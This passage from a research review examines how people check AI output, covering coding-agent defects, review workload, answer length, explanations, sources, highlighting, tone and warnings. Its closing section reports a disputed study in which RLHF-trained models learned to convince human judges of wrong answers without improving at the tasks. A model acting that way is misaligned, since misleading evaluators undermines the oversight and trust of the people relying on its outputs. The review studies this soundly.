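In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants did their own checking beyond the required checks. The researchers identified where each of the 43 unresolved cases went wrong by coding participants' messages to the agent and the examples they ran, and combining these with logs of their other actions.

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
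| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't successfully fix it | 4 |

A generic check might rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In the cost-benefit rule, such a check has a cost (c) but little chance of finding the error (q). Asking the agent has another weakness because a model's earlier replies can influence its later ones.

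Some people trusted the tests. One participant, referring to the example and the pre-merge checks, said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers also assumed that code was correct once it had passed its unit tests (small automatic tests of individual parts of a program). But a test can only reveal mistakes in the behavior it exercises. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't cover upper and lower case, tested that, and found the defect.

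In nine of the 43 unresolved cases, participants had already produced evidence of the defect, so they needed to interpret that evidence correctly or make a better repair rather than run more tests. If recognizing a defect counted as catching it, the catch rate would be about 45% instead of 39%.

Participants checked no more often in the second round than in the first, but they checked more effectively. The number who produced evidence of the defect rose from 15 of 36 to 20 of 35. Among those who had the evidence, the number who understood it rose from 11 of 15 to 19 of 20. Telling people to check more might therefore achieve less than helping them decide what to test. The smaller numbers are uncertain, though, because classifying participants' behavior takes judgment. A second researcher who independently classified about a quarter of the material agreed with the first researcher 75% of the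 time.

### Confidence and thoroughness

In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had resolved the defect, averaging 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second. Seeing the first-round results made little difference, as average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. Confidence was a similarly poor guide in the puzzle experiments.

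Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they resolved. People may be better at judging how much they have checked than whether the result is right. But finding a bug may also have made participants feel more thorough, which would explain some of the difference.

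### Programming skill

Better programmers resolved more silent defects. The rate was 16.7% for the 6 people who called themselves beginners, 39.1% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% for the 7 advanced ones. Experience with AI agents was unrelated to success. Similarly, the findings on doctors suggested that medical knowledge offered more protection than a course on AI.

The relationship with skill is uncertain because the beginner and advanced groups were small. The correlation is 0.34, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.6. A larger experiment found no such relationship. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions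 instead of whole programs, since assertions are much shorter.

Each participant judged up to ten assertions, about half of them wrong. They rejected 49.0% of the wrong assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones. That gives a d' of about 0.6, so they could tell wrong from right, though not well. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both correct and wrong assertions.

Programmers did particularly badly on one function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The AI-written assertion looked sensible but required the result to repeat an element whenever the first list did. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw a correct one accepted it. Adding an AI-written comment explaining the assertion didn't improve accuracy overall.

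Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or use of language models predicted accuracy. The difference between the two studies probably isn't due to the extra skill needed to repair code, because people in the agent experiment recognized the defect but didn't fix it in only four cases. Even good programmers may be unfamiliar with assertions and so have less of an advantage in judging them. Or the relationship in the smaller study may be partly due to chance.

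### Scrutiny after a visible failure

In interviews before the agent experiment, people said that an obvious mistake made them more careful. One recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some evidence that this effect fades quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between.

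If a single success has this large an effect, a warning would help little in ordinary use, where an agent may complete many tasks correctly between mistakes. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and even if the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% interval for 1 of 11 is almost zero to 41%. The two groups also had partly different tasks. The difference between them remained significant after adjusting for each task's average difficulty (p = 0.02), but those averages are rough because only about 12 people attempted each task.

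The 9% is also too low to be explained just by people's extra care wearing off. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, and people whose extra care had worn off should have done about as well. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start, or perhaps these six people were weaker programmers or unlucky. The 39% is an imperfect baseline, because half of those tasks were in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first.

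The published counts also differ slightly. The paper gives the overall rate after a visible failure as 40%, or 14 of 35, but 12 and 1 add up to 13. One of its significance tests (p = 0.023) fits 13 of 24 better than 12 of 24, so the missing case probably belongs to the group that had just seen a failure. That would make the difference slightly larger, but having only six people in the other group would still be a problem.

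The researchers call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". To test it properly, they would need to give everyone the same silent defect and randomly vary the number of correct tasks before it. With a little over 90 people per group, a fall from 50% to 30% would have an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

### Does spending longer help?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Some of the difference is time spent repairing and retesting the code after finding the defect, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught more defects.

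The link between time and success remains after adjusting for differences between people and rounds, but the adjustment doesn't separate time spent searching from time spent repairing. The tasks that took longest also didn't consistently have the highest success rates. People spent 8.7 minutes on Conflicts and almost all missed the defect, while they spent 6.1 minutes on Billing and most found it.

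Programmers in the assertion experiment didn't have to repair anything. They took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion, 27% longer than the 97 seconds they took when they accepted one. In the agent experiment, the difference was 86%. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but repair work could explain much of the larger difference.

Even the 26-second difference doesn't show that more time leads people to notice errors, because programmers may have taken longer when they had already noticed something. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. When these programmers worked through an example that would make an assertion fail, they were usually confirming a suspicion they already had.

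Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, found a similar correlation among students using a code completion tool. Students who spent longer on its suggestions did better on attention checks, while those who accepted more suggestions did worse. Attentive students may both take longer and do better on the checks, so this doesn't show that slowing someone down would help. In the experiment with hotel reviews, a financial penalty made people take longer without making them more accurate.

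Researchers could learn more if they stopped timing participants at the first sign that they suspect the defect, such as a test aimed at it. That would exclude most of the repair time. To find out whether a longer review helps people catch defects, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants a longer minimum review and compare catch rates.

### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

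Labeling code as AI-written might make reviewers more careful, as a visible failure might. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes falsely labeled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at labeled code for up to 60% longer, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many the reviewers found.

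In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Labeling code as written with AI changed neither their ratings nor the number of comments they left. Almost all of them used AI to write code themselves, so they may have learned little from the label. Some left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. The researchers don't report what share of the bugs the engineers caught, so the study can't show whether the label helped anyone find them.

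### When the volume of code doubles

Participants in these experiments had only a few pieces of code to review. At work, AI can increase the amount of code to review faster than a company can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI in June 2025. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before they go into the product.

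By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from an average of 21.2 a month to 44.3. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

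The change looks different in absolute numbers. The table below combines these percentages with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without a comment | about 50 | about 145 |
| No human review | 11 | about 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. This suggests reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review and handled the extra work by approving more or leaving it to automated tools.

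A reviewer may have read the code even if they approved it without comment, because good code may need none. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code, and the problem seems to be how much they had to review.

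Developers might also become less motivated to review code as the amount grows. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects comments from practitioners who say this, including one who finds a few hours of reading AI-generated code more draining than writing code for twice as long. These are opinions, and the company study didn't measure motivation.

The study also didn't measure how many defects reviewers caught. If the defect rate and the catch rate had both stayed the same, 3.1 times as many pull requests would have meant 3.1 times as many missed defects. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The researchers also found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But developers can only undo or fix a defect after somebody notices it, and that may take longer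 than two weeks if the defect is silent.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant built on language models. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had more than 4,000 automatic tests. In one case, the software saved an error page by mistake, and a model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at the company Hugging Face. A person looking at the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. This is weak evidence about software in general, because the study covered only silent failures in one system, and the system's owner classified them with an AI's help. But the failure that lasted 60 days shows that two weeks can be too short to judge whether a change was sound.

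The company study can't establish how much of the change in review was due to AI, because developers chose when to start using it and review practices changed at the same time. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output. A direct test would plant the same defects in code given to two groups of reviewers, give one group twice as much code to check in the same time, and compare the share of defects each group caught.

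Automated reviewers could make up for some of the missing human attention, but they may not help people find serious defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers using AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

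## How the length, tone and sourcing of an answer affect checking

A reviewer can run a program to see what it does, but someone who asks a chatbot a factual question may have little except the answer itself to judge it by. The same mistake can appear in a short or long answer, with or without links, in a friendly or flat tone. Designers can change these features much faster than users can gain expertise, so it is useful to know whether they affect how many errors people catch.

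A longer answer should raise c in the cost-benefit rule because it takes more effort to read. Fluent or friendly wording may lower people's estimate of p, the chance of an error. A link or a colored mark can show people where to look, which makes a check easier and more likely to succeed.

### Short, medium and long answers

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a modified version of the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. One question asked whether a statement about freedom of speech in modern society assumed that free speech hadn't always been important to democracy. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion.

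The researchers created seven wrong answers by changing only the conclusion of each. A careful reader could catch the error by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the analysis.

The answers were 42 to 150 words long. The researchers divided them into short, medium and long thirds, and used a statistical model to estimate how often people judged the answers in each third correctly. The difference between the z values of the two rejection rates is d'.

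| Length | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.69 − (−0.57) ≈ −0.1 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 0.11 − (−0.88) ≈ 1.0 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | −0.50 − (−0.82) ≈ 0.3 |

Taken at face value, the results show that people couldn't tell wrong short answers from correct ones and did much better with medium ones. One possible explanation is that a short analysis contains too little to expose a false conclusion, while a long one tires readers, who then skip to the end. The experiment didn't record reading time, so it can't test this explanation.

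The result is weak because the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, an average of two or three per length. If a length had two, and people caught one 80% of the time and the other 28%, the average would be 54%, the figure for medium answers. Gaps that large between errors are normal, as the silent defects in the coding agent's work showed.

Everyone also saw the same answer to each question, so the medium-length answers may have contained errors that were easier to spot. The statistical model accounts for some questions being harder than others, but there were too few questions to reliably separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. The model doesn't account for some people being more skeptical than others.

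The 95% intervals for the catch rates are wide: 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. Converting them to d' gives rough intervals of −0.8 to 0.5, 0.4 to 1.5 and −0.5 to 1.1, in the same order. The same rough method gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference in catch rate between medium and short answers, and about 0.07 for the difference between medium and long ones.

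In a better experiment, researchers would write each wrong answer at several lengths and show each person one at random. Friedman and colleagues suggest versions of 50, 100 and 150 words with the same information. Much longer answers would also be worth testing, since 150 words is a single paragraph.

### Explanations help right and wrong answers alike

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of questions differing in difficulty by varying the form of each answer separately from its content. In their study, 308 people answered factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, which is false because echidnas also lay eggs. Each participant saw eight answers, covering every combination of right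 or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph for each.

| Theta's answer came with | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
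| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Explanations made people reject fewer answers, both right and wrong. That is mostly a change in criterion (how readily people reject any answer), and the small change in sensitivity (d', how well they tell right answers from wrong ones) could easily be chance. Sources improved sensitivity, since they made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

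Two of the d' values are negative because the researchers chose hard questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore usually looked more plausible than the right one. As with the reasoning puzzles, many people who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway, so the differences between the rows matter more than the catch rates.

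People also rated how well each answer justified itself, on a seven-point scale. When answers came with an explanation but no sources, wrong ones averaged 5.51 and right ones 5.52, so the ratings did not separate wrong answers from right ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that when people lack the knowledge or time to judge an explanation's content, they judge it by surface qualities such as fluency. Fluency is nearly useless as a sign of truth, because a language model can write fluently in support of a right or a wrong answer.

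Explanations seem to discourage further checking as well. When Theta gave a wrong answer and nothing else, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. They couldn't ask one in the experiment, so we don't know whether the questions would have exposed the error.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrongly answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002).

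The contradictions arose by accident, so they occurred in only three questions, which people may have found easier than the others. The effect is still plausible, because noticing a contradiction takes no outside knowledge, but it is modest. People still followed about seven in ten of the self-contradictory answers, and Friedman and colleagues' participants missed many conclusions that contradicted the analysis above them.

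### Links that few people open

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and only 45 opened a link every time they had the chance. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people talked through their reasoning while using ChatGPT. They opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the larger study. Having to explain themselves may have made them more careful.

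When Theta was wrong and gave links, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, and people who didn't 24.2%. When it was wrong and gave no links, people answered correctly 19.5% of the time. Opening the links doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement, because people opened one for only a quarter of the wrong answers that had them. If unopened links had made no difference, opening one would have had to raise accuracy from about 5% to 37% to produce the overall improvement. The links may have hinted at the answer before anyone opened them, though chance could account for some of the gap.

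The sources were also unusually good, all of them real and relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. This is a serious concern because they found that people seldom open links.

Most chatbots explain their answers. In this study, adding sources to an explained answer raised the catch rate from 17.2% to 23.1%, a gain of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 10 points when sources were added to an answer without an explanation. One possible reason is that a satisfying explanation makes people less inclined to look further. People opened links slightly less often when they also had an explanation, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09).

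### Searching with a language model

A list of search results makes people look at sources, while a chatbot gives them a finished answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared the two by asking 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a GPT-3.5 tool that answered in sentences without links.

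On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and people with the language model took about half as long as people with the search engine. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the seats up instead of down. On that pair, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the language model.

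The 47% of model users who chose correctly (24 of 51) had all received accurate responses, so they hadn't caught an error. The other 27 got the wrong figure and all chose the wrong vehicle. The catch rate was therefore zero, though with only 27 people the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. Many of the 24 had put the question in their own words or broken it into several smaller ones, and the model then gave them the right figures. Most of the people who sent a single query and got a wrong response had pasted in the whole question.

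People using the search engine did better partly because the pages they found had the right number, so the experiment doesn't show that they were better at spotting mistakes. The model's users had little warning of its mistakes. They rated the reliability of their results as highly as the search group did, and they enjoyed the task considerably more.

### Marking doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues showed some of the 120 participants a color cue for GPT-3's confidence. As a rough measure of confidence, they used the probability that GPT-3 assigns to each small piece of text it generates. One group saw a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or lower and in green if it was higher. Another group saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text.

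On a difficult third pair of vehicles, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting and 58% of those who saw red and green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw a red number and asked again. Among people whose first query requested the full comparison, 15 of the 31 with highlighting asked again, compared with 2 of the 19 without it.

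The highlighting also directed people's effort well. On the previous pair, where the model's figures were right, only 5 of the 24 people with highlighting sent a follow-up. If the highlighting had made people more suspicious in general, more of them would have checked unnecessarily.

Checking was easier in this study than it usually is. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so anyone who asked again would get the right figure. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake, particularly within the same conversation. Even though checking took little effort and was almost certain to work, about half of the people who had asked for the full comparison didn't check.

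### Errors that nobody marks

The experiment tested whether people respond to marks on doubtful numbers. It doesn't show what happens when a wrong number is unmarked or appears in green. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong number, and Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities don't reliably track correctness.

People might assume that an unflagged number has passed a check. The closest evidence comes from the prescribing software, which reduced the share of errors students caught from 51% to 22% when it failed to flag them.

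Suppose people catch 25% of errors in plain text and 55% of errors in red. If highlighting reduces the catch rate for unmarked errors in the same proportion as the silent software did, it falls to about 11%. The overall catch rate is then

55% × m + 11% × (1 − m),

where m is the share of errors that the system marks. Highlighting helps only if m is above about 32%. If the system marks 60% of errors, people catch 37% overall. If it marks 20%, they catch 20%, fewer than with no highlighting at all.

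These figures are only illustrative, because prescribing alerts and colored numbers may affect people differently. Red marks alone could be less risky than red and green together, since green explicitly marks a number as correct. Researchers could test this by showing the same wrong number in red, in green, unmarked among marked numbers, and in text with no marks.

Which parts are highlighted also matters. In an earlier experiment with programmers, cited by Spatharioti and colleagues, highlighting code that a person was likely to edit worked better than highlighting code that the model gave a low probability. Highlights are presumably most useful when they predict which parts need correcting.

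### A friendly tone

*The Decision to Verify* describes a test of whether warmth makes people less critical. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and they could search the web freely. About half used a neutral chatbot. For the others, the model rewrote the same answers with emojis and emotional language, beginning with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic further.

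People were more likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm (p = 0.03). Warmth roughly doubled the odds, which would turn a 50% chance into about 67%. But when the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not significantly reduce how often people answered correctly (p = 0.35). Both results are possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. Warmth may partly have moved people from one mistake to another.

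The next table converts the study's estimates into odds ratios. Apart from warmth, each row shows the effect of one standard deviation.

| Factor | Choosing the chatbot's wrong answer | Choosing the chatbot's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Trust in chatbots | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.21 |

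Warmth, trust and familiarity all went with more agreement, by similar amounts, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This looks like a change in how readily people agree, not in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers emphasize the effect of warmth on wrong answers because its effect on right answers just missed significance (p = 0.057), but the two estimates are nearly the same size and neither is very certain.

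The manipulation was also fairly weak. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.7. A colder chatbot might have produced a larger difference. The added greeting and closing line also made the warm answers slightly longer.

Surprisingly, familiarity made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. The researchers had picked wrong answers that came up often in misleading search results, so people who knew a little about a topic may have seen them before. Knowledge protected the advanced radiology residents, but vaguely remembering a claim may make people more likely to accept it.

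Perceived difficulty had the largest association, but participants rated difficulty only after answering and trust only at the end, so catching an error may have changed both ratings.

Checking depended mostly on the person. On every one of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one ordinary web page, while 63 people never visited one. Only 1% of those visits were to links the chatbot had supplied, which again suggests that people mostly don't read the sources in an answer. Visiting more pages didn't reliably help people overcome a wrong answer, but the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a search was less likely to succeed than usual.

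### Warning people about errors

A warning is easier to add than highlighting, because nobody has to work out which answers are doubtful. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in an invented medical task. Participants decided whether each tissue sample showed a disease, based on which of two cell colors was more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 split of colors. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

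The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong. The rates for the second experiment are averages across two subgroups.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
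| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

From their first experiment, Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to tell people how often an AI is wrong than how often it is right. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between those two groups was not significant. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no information, in the second half of the AI phase.

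The general warning told people that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. It reduced errors significantly in the second experiment (p = 0.005) but had no significant effect in the third while the AI was on. The warning probably helps a little, since averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points during the AI phase, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 16.

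A warning clearly doesn't solve the problem. In the third experiment, people who had no AI advice misclassified only 4% of these samples, while people who had AI advice made eight times as many errors even after a warning. Nearly all the errors in the two groups with AI advice therefore came from following the AI.

The effect after the AI was switched off is also less certain than the paper's title implies. In the third experiment, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI's advice, while warned people did not. But warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly when compared directly.

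In the first two experiments, people who received a warning made about as many errors as those who didn't on samples where the AI was right, so the warning doesn't seem to have made them reject good advice.

Most people already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, over 80% of those with AI advice said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had received a warning. On average, they estimated that about 20% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. A warning can't add much if people already know roughly how often the AI is wrong. They needed to know which recommendations to doubt, and a red mark on a particular number shows them.

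### Training models on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate outputs and the training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Kim and colleagues point out that people tend to favor longer, more detailed explanations, so this training may be one reason chatbots explain so much. In their experiment, when a wrong answer came with an explanation, the rating of its justification rose from 2.8 to 5.5. A model trained on such ratings would learn to explain its mistakes persuasively.

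In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's outputs were correct, using reading questions from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS. After RLHF training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Wen and colleagues report that the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

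Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on that evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain many of the findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and made it easy for a model to earn high scores without doing the task properly. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims.

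Chandna and colleagues question whether the 2024 experiments showed models learning to mislead people under ordinary training, but they do not dispute that training on approval rewards a model for doing so. A corrected version of one experiment can't rule out the effect elsewhere, so its size in current chatbots remains unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to train a model with sound code, collect wrong answers to the same questions from before and after the training, and ask people to judge them without knowing which came from before and which from after. They would also need to include correct answers, because a more persuasive model may lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong.
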